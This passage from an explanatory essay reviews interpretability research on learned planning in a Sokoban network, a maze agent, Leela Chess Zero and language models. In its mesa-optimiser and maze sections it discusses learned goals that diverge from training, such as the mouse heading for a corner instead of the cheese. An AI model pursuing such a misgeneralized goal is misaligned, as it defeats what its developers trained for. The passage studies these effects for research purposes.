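3. There are enough steps in sequence. This too is necessary, but the number depends on how far ahead the agent has to look and how its parts connect. Running the same circuits repeatedly is only a help, since a stack of layers can do the same work up to a fixed limit.

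4. Something settles conflicts. An agent with one body needs this in order to act at all, and for planning the outcome has to depend on the predictions. The fixed priorities of Kirsh's insect don't. A separate judge isn't necessary. The agent on the map just takes the lowest number, and it could break ties at random.

Other features make planning more efficient or more general, including rules with variables, movable pointers like Chapman's markers, advice about which options to try first, and concepts. A central controller may also help, but the map works without one.

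Small shards that only connect the senses to the muscles meet only part of the fourth condition, because they can settle conflicts but can't do so by predicting results. The proto-planning rules in Pope and Turner's juice story do better, but only one step ahead. To look two steps ahead, one rule would have to produce an imagined situation that other rules could respond to as if it were real. This requires circuits that can hold the imagined situation for a while, as parts of the brain can. Training must also strengthen rules that at first affect only memory and are rewarded later. This seems to have happened in a network that learned to play Sokoban.

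## A trained network in which local rules plan

In 2019 researchers at DeepMind tested whether reward alone could produce planning in a network with no planner built in. They chose Sokoban, a box-pushing game, because many mistakes are permanent. In each level, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight area. They trained networks on up to 900,000 computer-generated levels and tested them on different ones, so memorised solutions would not have helped.

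*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) calls its design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The version later researchers studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers and makes three passes through them before each move. Each layer has a memory of 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square of the board. These numbers carry over from pass to pass and from move to move.

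In each round, a square's new numbers depend on the picture of the board and on the memory at that square and its eight neighbours. The network computes these numbers with small grids of connection strengths called kernels. It uses the same kernels on every square, which is known as convolution. It also sends a rough summary of the whole board to every square. A final stage turns the last layer's numbers into a move.

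This design provides the lasting numbers, repeated rounds and access to neighbours that the circuits on the twelve-square map needed, but not the rule. The kernels start out random, and reward shapes them. In the copy of the network that later studies used, the player earns 1 point for getting a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. Training never rewards the network for predicting what the board will look like.

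After a billion moves of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of new levels, while three networks with structures designed for planning solved between 56 and 84 per cent. Guez and colleagues also held the player still for up to ten moves at the start of a level, which gave the network more rounds on the same picture. With the extra rounds, DRC(3,3) solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network whose memory wasn't laid out like the board did not improve with them.

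Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, so they counted this gain as a sign of it. In 2024 the research group FAR AI described its own copy of the network in a post, *Pacing outside the box*. A commenter asked whether the extra rounds might only produce a more elaborate description of the present board. All thinking-time tests leave this question open, and answering it required looking inside the network.

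### Future moves in the memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC(3,3) and searched its memory for plans. They used linear probes, which predict a fact from a weighted sum of numbers in the network's memory. One probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

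Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read only the picture. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute the solution from the picture alone. Probes that read the memory at a single square did almost as well as probes that also read the memory at neighbouring squares, so the network stores its information about each square at that square.

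Together, the guesses trace routes across the board. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network started with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. Five waiting moves at the start gave the network 15 extra rounds, and the routes in its memory came to match its later moves more closely.

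To test whether the network acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which one box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. Normally the network takes the short route. They added two patterns to its memory, one for "no box will leave this square" along the short route and one for the first push of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the network pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. In another 200 levels, they tried to redirect the player's walk and succeeded in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns.

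Those levels were simple and made by hand. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used difficult standard levels, and its probe still predicted at least 90 per cent of box pushes 50 moves in advance. Edits changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, and could send the box in at least one of the three other directions in 82.5 per cent. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed and followed a better one, which suggests that it keeps revising its plan as it plays.

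### Walking in circles to gain time

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles start in the first five moves of a level. Making the network wait six moves first eliminated about 75 per cent of these early circles. The plan in its memory grew by 2.03 squares per move during circles, compared with 1.37 at the same stage of other levels. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, and those versions replaced many of the circles with standing still. The network seems to have learned to plan for more rounds before making pushes it can't undo.

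The six waiting moves raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. In levels that the network could solve only with the extra time, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it didn't have that time. The waiting moves helped most in levels with long solutions, where foresight matters most, and this largely answers the commenter's question.

Another comment under FAR AI's post suggests that a "confusion" shard causes the pacing. An unfinished plan would trigger the shard, and its response would be to walk in a circle. This fits the definition of a shard well, but it is a guess, and the commenter did not identify a circuit that does this.

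Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of producing several plans, scoring each and choosing the best. They could not find where it stored a score for each plan. The benefit of extra time was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They showed that the network had plans but did not explain how it made them.

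### Channels that store a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), who were part of the team, worked out much of the network's method by examining its kernels. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected all 96 of the network's channels and found that they could read most of its plan without a probe.

Suppose a box, B, has to reach a target, T, two squares down and two to the right. The diagram leaves out the player and the surrounding squares.

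```
B  .  .
.  .  .
.  .  T
```

If the network plans to push the box down and then right, a "box-down" channel has high numbers on the first two squares of the route, and a "box-right" channel has high numbers on the next two:

```
↓  .  .
↓  .  .
→  →  T
```

Taufeeque and colleagues call these "path channels". Of the 59 path channels, 20 are for pushing boxes, 10 are for the player's own steps and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark the targets, eight contain the next move and 21 have no clear meaning.

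Each direction has several channels, some for roughly the next ten moves and some for later ones. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves to a short-term channel.

To test how much the plan depends on these channels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored, leaving only what the network could work out again from the latest picture. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the 37 others cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference is not only because there are more path channels.

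They also edited the channels in 10,000 positions to make the network choose a different move:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |

The two highest scores provide the least evidence about planning, because they come from channels just before the output. The score for the box channels is more informative and slightly higher than the earlier probe's 82.5 per cent. The player channels score lower partly because they affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box.

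### How one route wins

The box in the diagram could equally well go right first and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues traced what happens in a level with two equally good routes like these:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets in the picture. They activate box-down and box-right on the box's own square, and also activate the squares from which a box could enter the target. By the second round, both routes have started at both ends.

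2. Other kernels extend the routes. One of them works like the rule "if box-down is active on the square above, activate it here". This carries a route forward, because a box pushed down from the square above would arrive here. A mirror-image kernel carries routes backward from the target. Weaker kernels add turns, for example from box-down to box-right, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

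3. Kernels that respond to walls and targets add negative numbers, which stop a route from running into a wall or past its target.

4. The two routes conflict on the box's own square, where box-down and box-right are both active. Short-term channels for different directions weaken one another wherever they meet. Box-down reinforces itself slightly more than box-right does, so it wins on this square by the sixth round, and the other route fades.

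5. Further kernels copy the route into the player's channels, shifted by one square, because the player has to stand above the box to push it down. The player's channels also find a way to that position. The next-move channels then pick out the direction on the player's square. After each push, the new picture causes the network to erase the part of the route that the box has completed.

When the researchers cut the connections between box-down and box-right, both routes stayed active. This confirms that the competition in step 4 determines the route.

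The kernels in step 2 contain a small part of a world model. Pushing a box down moves it one square down, and the kernel moves the activity by the same amount. Each kernel covers only one push, and the network builds a long route by applying these kernels repeatedly.

### Undoing a dead end

The same kernels can also undo part of a route. In a 20-by-20 level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue upwards or turn, and it continued upwards because the straight kernels are stronger. It then met a wall, turned, and ran into another wall, where the channel's number became negative. The extension kernels spread this negative number back along the route, which weakened the upward direction at the junction. The route then turned at the junction instead and joined the one growing from the box.

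Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative numbers at the second wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They made the same change in 512 other levels, at places where part of a route had suddenly faded next to a negative number. This prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term channels. The short-term figure is unsurprisingly lower, because competition between directions also causes fading there.

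The researchers changed an internal prediction about whether a box can go through a particular square, and the plan changed to match. Tests of behaviour can't provide this sort of evidence. The network meets the earlier definition of planning because a worse forecast for one route leads it to choose another.

### Larger boards and repeat studies

The explanation also helped the researchers repair a failure. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with a different final stage it can play on larger ones. It failed on a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level because the numbers along a route faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the strengths of the memory-update kernels by 1.2, the routes grew further and the network solved the level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix shows a network with that setting stuck in a loop on the same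 level. This was a single hand-built level, so the result supports the account of how routes grow but doesn't show that the network can handle large boards in general.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found the basic mechanism, path channels and extension kernels, in all of them. Most also clearly showed the competition between directions. The account still doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

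In October 2026, Du and Chung had AI agents investigate the question again (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026). They gave six agents a trained network and asked whether it forms plans and how these guide its behaviour. The agents had no web access and worked in Station, an environment where they could run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' findings into 11 parts. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 parts, or 75.8 per cent. Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent.

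The agents were best at finding future moves in the network's memory. They were weaker at changing those moves, and they missed that routes grow from both ends. Their work somewhat supports the claim that the network stores plans, because they chose their own analyses. This support isn't fully independent, since the models behind the agents date from 2026 and may have been trained on the original paper. But recalling the paper can't fully explain the agents' results, because the less successful systems used the same models.

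The study adds almost nothing about how simple parts combine, because none of the 11 findings concerns the kernels. The agents also proposed 24 lines of research that the original paper hadn't covered. One of that paper's authors scored 75 per cent of them 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused too much on minor details.

### How the network evaluates routes

The path channels don't record how long a route is, unlike the numbers on the twelve-square map. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a box that could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They started the network with both routes in its memory, except for the last two squares of each. The network filled in both routes and chose the longer one because its activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter had two, the network chose the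 shorter one.

Short routes therefore usually win because they connect sooner. In the planning formula, the score V measures little more than whether a route connects, and timing and strength decide between the routes that do. This may be why the 2024 study found no score for each plan. The network does plan, but it compares its options very little.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. AI safety researchers worry that such a system's goal might differ from the one that training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles the question of whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. They also point to a small mismatch between the network's goal and its training, since training penalised every move but the path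 channels ignore path length.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search through possible options. The network meets this requirement loosely. It develops partial routes, abandons those that fail and continues with others, but it doesn't list finished plans and compare them.

The network's goal is also very narrow. FAR AI's *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network that could connect any two points in a maze. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" but says it can pursue only a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network is limited in the same way, since its plans change if someone moves the targets, but nobody can ask it to keep a box off a target. "Mesa-optimiser" is a defensible label for it as long as readers don't take it to imply a mind that could adopt other aims.

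### Whether the kernels count as shards

The network is good evidence for part of what shard theorists need to show. Each extension kernel has a trigger and a response, was shaped by reward, and is far too simple to plan by itself. Together, the kernels plan dozens of moves ahead. This is close to the view that a collection can plan even though none of its members does.

DRC(3,3)'s performance also supports the conclusion that how a network is connected matters more than its size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues compared DRC(3,3), which has 1.29 million adjustable connection strengths, with a non-recurrent network that has 3.07 million. The larger network solved 59.4 per cent of the medium-difficulty levels, and DRC(3,3) solved 76.6 per cent.

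The evidence that shards in general would combine like this is much weaker. Convolution gives the network a large advantage, because a rule learned on one square applies to all the others. A kernel from one channel to another has nine connection strengths. Without convolution, a 10-by-10 board would need about 900, and the network would have to learn the rule separately for each square. The baby who learns to pull a blanket to get juice has no such advantage, and the rule may not carry over to a set of keys.

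The kernels also developed differently from the shards in the juice story, where the grabbing rule earned a reward by itself and later rules built on it. In the Sokoban network, one training process adjusted all the kernels at once according to the same total reward. The competition between directions was missing for the first 10 million moves and fully present by 19 million, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. But the measurements don't establish whether short routes first earned rewards by themselves and longer ones developed from them, as one would expect from shard theory.

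Finally, the kernels don't have separate aims. A person who lost a juice shard would want juice less, whereas a network that lost its box-down channels would have trouble planning downward pushes for every box but would keep the same goal. When box-down competes with box-right, both serve the goal of getting the box to a target. Nothing in Sokoban requires the network to settle a conflict between two goals, as a person must when choosing between juice and a friend's company.

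## Mixed cases in mazes, chess and language models

The Sokoban network has one goal and plans for it in nearly the same way on every level. Other trained networks are less uniform. They may look ahead in one situation and follow a rule of thumb in another, or do both at once and get conflicting answers.

### Cheese or corner

When Turner moved from theory to experiments, he supervised a study of a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why the mouse did one or the other in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

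The analysis focused on decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. In about 5,200 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square, and the number of steps along the corridors from the cheese to the decision square.

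The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. A planner designed to reach the cheese quickly would respond only to the number of steps, because nearby cheese can still take many steps to reach if it is behind a wall. The result makes more sense if cheese that looks close triggers a response, and Turner had expected it on the basis of shard theory. The cheese's distance from the corner also mattered. The mouse made a detour of four squares for cheese on the right-hand side of one maze, but in another it ignored cheese two squares from its starting point at the bottom left.

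Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. Halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the maze. In eleven of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with those from a different maze. This changed the preferred move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

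When the researchers set just one of 32,768 numbers, in a single cheese channel, to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for places near the usual route to the corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other cheese circuits that the researchers didn't find.

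They also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was moving. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the difference instead had almost no effect. This suggests that the subtraction mostly hides the cheese from the later layers rather than reducing a general desire for it. A similar edit made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and the two edits didn't interfere with each other when combined.

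Turner took this as evidence that the network has several shards, including one for cheese and one for the top right, whose activity varies with the situation. He also argued that the results count against a common picture of training, in which reward selects a single goal that earns as much reward as possible. Going to the corner never earned the full reward by itself, because the mouse still had to find the cheese among the squares there.

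One critic replied that the training was too narrow to support such a general conclusion. The critic expected that if the cheese had appeared in more varied places, the mouse would nearly always have found it, and a single goal would have described its behaviour better. The mouse did find the cheese more often when training used a larger block of squares, although Turner reported that a network trained with a 15-by-15 block still sometimes went to the corner. The critic is right to question how long such shards would survive better training. But in the network that Mini and colleagues studied, reward had built two influences that depended on context, as shard theory predicts.

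### Votes on the next step

A follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last layers before the network chooses a move. Many channels there had a simple meaning, such as "go up" or "go right". In training-like mazes, a high total in the "up" channel meant the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was placed differently than in training, the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time after a high total, but the cheese was usually in another direction.

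Switching off the "up" channel could therefore help the mouse reach the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, it raised the share in which the mouse succeeded from 40 to 52 per cent. The author hypothesizes that separate components each add support for a move, the last layers sum that support, and the mouse makes the move with the highest total. On this account, the cheese and corner influences compete over the next step, and the network never has to compare a whole plan for reaching the cheese with a whole plan for reaching the corner.

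Neither study shows that the network plans. The edits change where the mouse goes, but nobody has found a stored route like those in the Sokoban network, or changed a forecast to see whether the network's choice changes too. The mazes are also easy in that they have no loops. There is only one path between any two squares, so the mouse never has to compare a long route with a short one. As *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* points out, a network can solve such a maze by blocking off dead ends until only the path is left.

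Still, the network must compute something about where corridors lead. In two mazes that differed by a single wall, the path to the cheese led up in the first and right in the second, and the total in the "up" channel was 36.7 in the first and 1.9 in the second. A reflex that responded only to the direction of the cheese wouldn't distinguish the two mazes. The most likely description is a path-finding process of unknown form that serves two competing targets, with reflex-like votes at the end.

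Several shards may share the same channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a network that has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels. In a maze without locks, where the agent could take any object first, it chose the blue key 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made it choose the green key 94 per cent of the time, and it still found its way. A search for a separate green-key circuit would have missed this. The keys are stages of a single task, though, so this network is weaker evidence about rival values than the mouse is. *Exploring shard like behavior*, another study of the mouse, notes that nobody has settled what a shard is mechanistically.

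### Looking ahead in chess

In chess, a move that looks terrible can win two moves later, so a network that plays well in such positions is more likely to be looking ahead. Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network that suggests moves with a search program that explores them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses each move in a single pass. It is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

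In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of this checkmate, so a network that looks ahead should have important information about h4 before it moves the knight.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's, because simple rules of thumb would then be unlikely to explain the difference. They ran Leela on both positions and copied its activity on one square, in one layer, from the changed position into the original. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where White's second move would land, the average effect was like reducing the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most influential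 other square, it was like reducing it to about 37 per cent. These comparisons exclude the changed square and the square where the first move lands, since both would obviously matter.

They also found some of the connections that carry this information. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads. One head often carries information from the landing square of White's second move back to the landing square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one link, a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, did at least as much damage as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in the probability of the right move. Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. If the later move was by a rook, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square. This type of cut did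 at least that much damage in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer solutions.

A head that links squares a knight's move apart is a simple part, much like a Sokoban kernel that moves a box by one square. It holds a small piece of a world model and can't choose a move by itself. Jenner and colleagues did not explain how Leela combines these parts. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't show that the network compares several lines. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, by starting with 900,000 and keeping the roughly 22,500 that Leela could solve and the weaker network couldn't. Leela may therefore play most ordinary moves without looking ahead.

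Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How it looks ahead also varies a lot from position to position. These findings bring the network closer to planning in the strict sense, but that would also require it to choose between lines by their results.

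In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a similar transformer on evaluations from the chess program Stockfish, and it approached grandmaster level without a separate program to explore moves. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network could have learned to look ahead internally, since its design and strength are close to Leela's. The result therefore doesn't show that chess at this level needs no search.

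These are now historical results about fairly small networks of fixed size. They are still useful because researchers have studied few stronger systems in as much detail.

### When caution overrides a winning move

Leela may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its playing strength rises slowly through most of the layers and then quickly, reaching about 1,080 on the paper's rating scale after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 after the final layer.

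Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela ranked the winning move first but the final layer replaced it. They call these forgotten puzzles. Almost half ended in checkmate, and 87 per cent involved a sacrifice, in which a player gives up a piece for a later gain. Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Leela also estimates who will win, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles its estimate was more favourable after the winning move than after the move it chose.

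The look-ahead was working in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, they found similar patterns but somewhat smaller effects. A probe of the network's activity could predict the player's move after next up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the result. They measured how much each layer favoured moves with particular effects, such as making the player's own king safer or reducing the opponent's threats. The late layers gave more weight to safety. When they reduced the weight on the opponent's threats just before the final layer, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

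The training goal doesn't explain the mistake, because Leela's network learns to match the search program's results, and on the forgotten puzzles that program would have put 93 per cent of its weight on the right move. Sandmann and colleagues think the network learned to be cautious, which is sensible in most games, and stays cautious in unusual positions where that is wrong. Their measures of safety came from an older version of Stockfish and may not match whatever Leela represents, and they didn't find the circuit responsible. But the success of the edit makes their explanation fairly convincing.

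Leela's prediction of where a move leads is therefore only one influence on its decision. When the prediction outweighs the rules of thumb, the network plans, or at least acts on foresight. In a forgotten puzzle, it makes the prediction but follows the rules of thumb anyway. This resembles the mouse's competing pushes, except that one of Leela's competing influences is a prediction several moves ahead.

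### Sums without a procedure

Language models write text by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. They can do simple arithmetic without writing out any steps. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that they do this with a collection of heuristics rather than something like the method taught in school. Sandmann and colleagues contrast this result with the evidence for learned algorithms.

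Suppose a model has to add 47 and 36. One component might favour every answer from 80 to 89, and another every answer that ends in 3. Neither can do the sum alone, but 83 is the only answer that both favour. With enough overlapping components like these, the model gets most such sums right.

This is a clear case of simple triggered parts being much more capable together than alone, but it involves no planning. Each rule responds to the sum it is given, and none predicts what an action would lead to. So even if shards combine into something clever, it needn't be a planner.

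### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Writing a sentence sometimes requires foresight. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". If it writes "a" because "a" is more common, it makes a mistake it could have avoided by looking one word ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used sentences like this to test five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that the model doesn't write out. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that fit the later word. Showing that a probe can predict the later word is not enough, because a probe could also do this for a model that always wrote the same word.

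All five models usually wrote "a" when it was right. The two smallest always wrote "a", the middle two did better, and the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. In a similar test with "is" and "are", small models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they didn't fail just because they couldn't find the later word.

To see what caused this, Hanna and Ameisen split the models' activity into features, components that each respond to roughly one concept. They found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in sentences that the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", the usual choice, so the foresight seems to matter mainly when the model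 has to depart from that choice.

This is very limited planning. The model predicts only one later word, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it compares several possible sentences. But that prediction affects an earlier choice, which the arithmetic rules can't do.

### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet needs more foresight, because the writer has to lead up to the rhyme. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. After a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for the rhyming word were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced them with features for another word, the model wrote a line that led up to that word in 70 per cent of 25 poems. However, they saw features for the planned word in only about half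 of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less of this in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but mostly by a simpler trigger-and-response method that needed almost no planning. When the model began the second line, it represented little about how the line would end. Later, when features for "near the end of a line" became active, they caused the model to retrieve the sound from the end of the first line and produce a matching word.

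Changing the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line led the larger models to use the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the rest of the second line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line did. In a minority of couplets, though, the larger models seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words in advance.

Jacopin (*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, 2026) tried to replicate the Claude result on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, the prompt stopped just before the last word of a poem. The natural rhyme was with "about", and Jacopin suppressed the features for that sound and added one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about one in 20 million to 46 per cent when the change was made at the final position, but the same change had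 no effect at the other 30 positions.

Jacopin first presented this as a replication, but corrected the claim in July 2026. In Claude, the position where changes affected the rhyme was the line break, a whole line before the rhyming word. In the small models, it was the last position before the rhyming word, and changes at the line break had no effect. The experiment shows that one position matters most for the choice of rhyme, but is weak evidence of planning far ahead.

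Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan further ahead because it is larger, but its training also differed, and nobody outside Anthropic can examine it in the same way. The Qwen-3 results are better evidence about the effect of size because the models belong to one family.

### A good route on a bad map

A model can also do well in familiar cases without a coherent picture of its environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave legal turns and found good routes. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. The models also did much worse when forced to take detours.

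In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues found something similar with a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. It had apparently learned enough regularities to continue an orbit without learning the simple law behind them.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that can achieve a wide range of deep goals. The taxi models' trouble with detours suggests that they aren't such agents. A planner whose world model has imaginary streets can still plan, but its plans will fail when they depend on those streets.

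### Thinking on paper

All these experiments concern what a network can do in one pass or between one word and the next. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the number of layers mostly no longer limits how far ahead they can look.

Suppose a model can predict the result of one move in the eight puzzle, the sliding-tile game that Soar plays, in a single pass, but not the result of two. It can write down the board after the first move. That board is then part of its input, so it only has to predict one more move to get the result of the second. The model can write out three lines of play this way, score each one, and read the scores before it chooses. The text it has written works as a shared working memory, as in Soar.

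Writing also lets a model do more steps of computation in sequence. If a model has 60 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, the last token can depend on a chain of 60,000 layers of computation. Only some of the results pass from one token to the next, and the model has to write down the right ones, but the shortness of a single pass no longer matters much. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer transformer, which writes down each point it visits, is a simple example.

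The components that produce the text could be shard-like. A model might have one habit of listing alternatives when a problem looks hard, another of checking results, and a third of going back when a check fails. No single habit is a planner, but together they can generate courses of action, predict their results and compare them. Training can also strengthen these habits, because developers reward models for written reasoning that leads to a correct answer, which makes similar reasoning more likely. This account comes closer than the juice story does to explaining how an adult compares two careers, since people also talk to themselves and make lists.

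A language model's written reasoning doesn't always cause its answer. The model may reach an answer first and then write an argument for it. Researchers can check this the same way as for the Sokoban network, by changing a prediction in the text, such as the score of one line of play, and seeing whether the choice changes. If it doesn't, the written comparison didn't determine the choice.

### What a 27-hour task measures

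Current models can complete long tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months.

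Such results would be hard to explain by a stock of fixed reactions, since a long software project combines circumstances in new ways. These models plan in the behavioural sense, but we can't infer from a time horizon how far ahead a model looks or which part of the system does the looking ahead. A programmer who needs 27 hours for a job doesn't foresee every step at the start. Much of the work is running the program, reading the error message and fixing the fault, and an agent can do a lot of this by reacting to each result. It can also keep notes and files. Two models with the same time horizon could reach it by different mixtures of foresight, memory, and trial and error.

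### Whether scale replaces heuristics

The Qwen-3 models have a bias toward "a" over "an" at every size, and features for the later word become strong enough to override it only in the larger models. The smallest models seldom have such features active. The middle-sized ones have many more active when they get "an" right than when they get it wrong, and the largest has many active in both cases. If larger networks replaced their heuristics with a general planner, one would expect the bias to matter less as the planner improved, and these models don't show that.

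The planning also develops separately for each task. Hanna and Ameisen call it "piecemeal" because the circuits for "an" and for rhymes are different. They suggest that a model learns to plan for a task only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve, and only if the task is common enough to justify the capacity used. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct earlier words even when the model would have got them wrong. A model that has to continue from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, may face more pressure to look ahead.

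This evidence suggests that larger networks gain planning while keeping their heuristics, and blend the two. The blend is imperfect in Leela, a strong chess network trained to match a search program, where a bias toward caution still overrides some winning moves that the network has computed. The evidence about scale comes from one family of models with at most 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the best current systems, so larger models might contain a more unified planner. But a model that reasons in writing has less need for a unified planner within a single forward pass, because it can plan over many steps by responding to what it has already written. Its heuristics can still influence every line it writes.

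## What the size and wiring of the neocortex contribute

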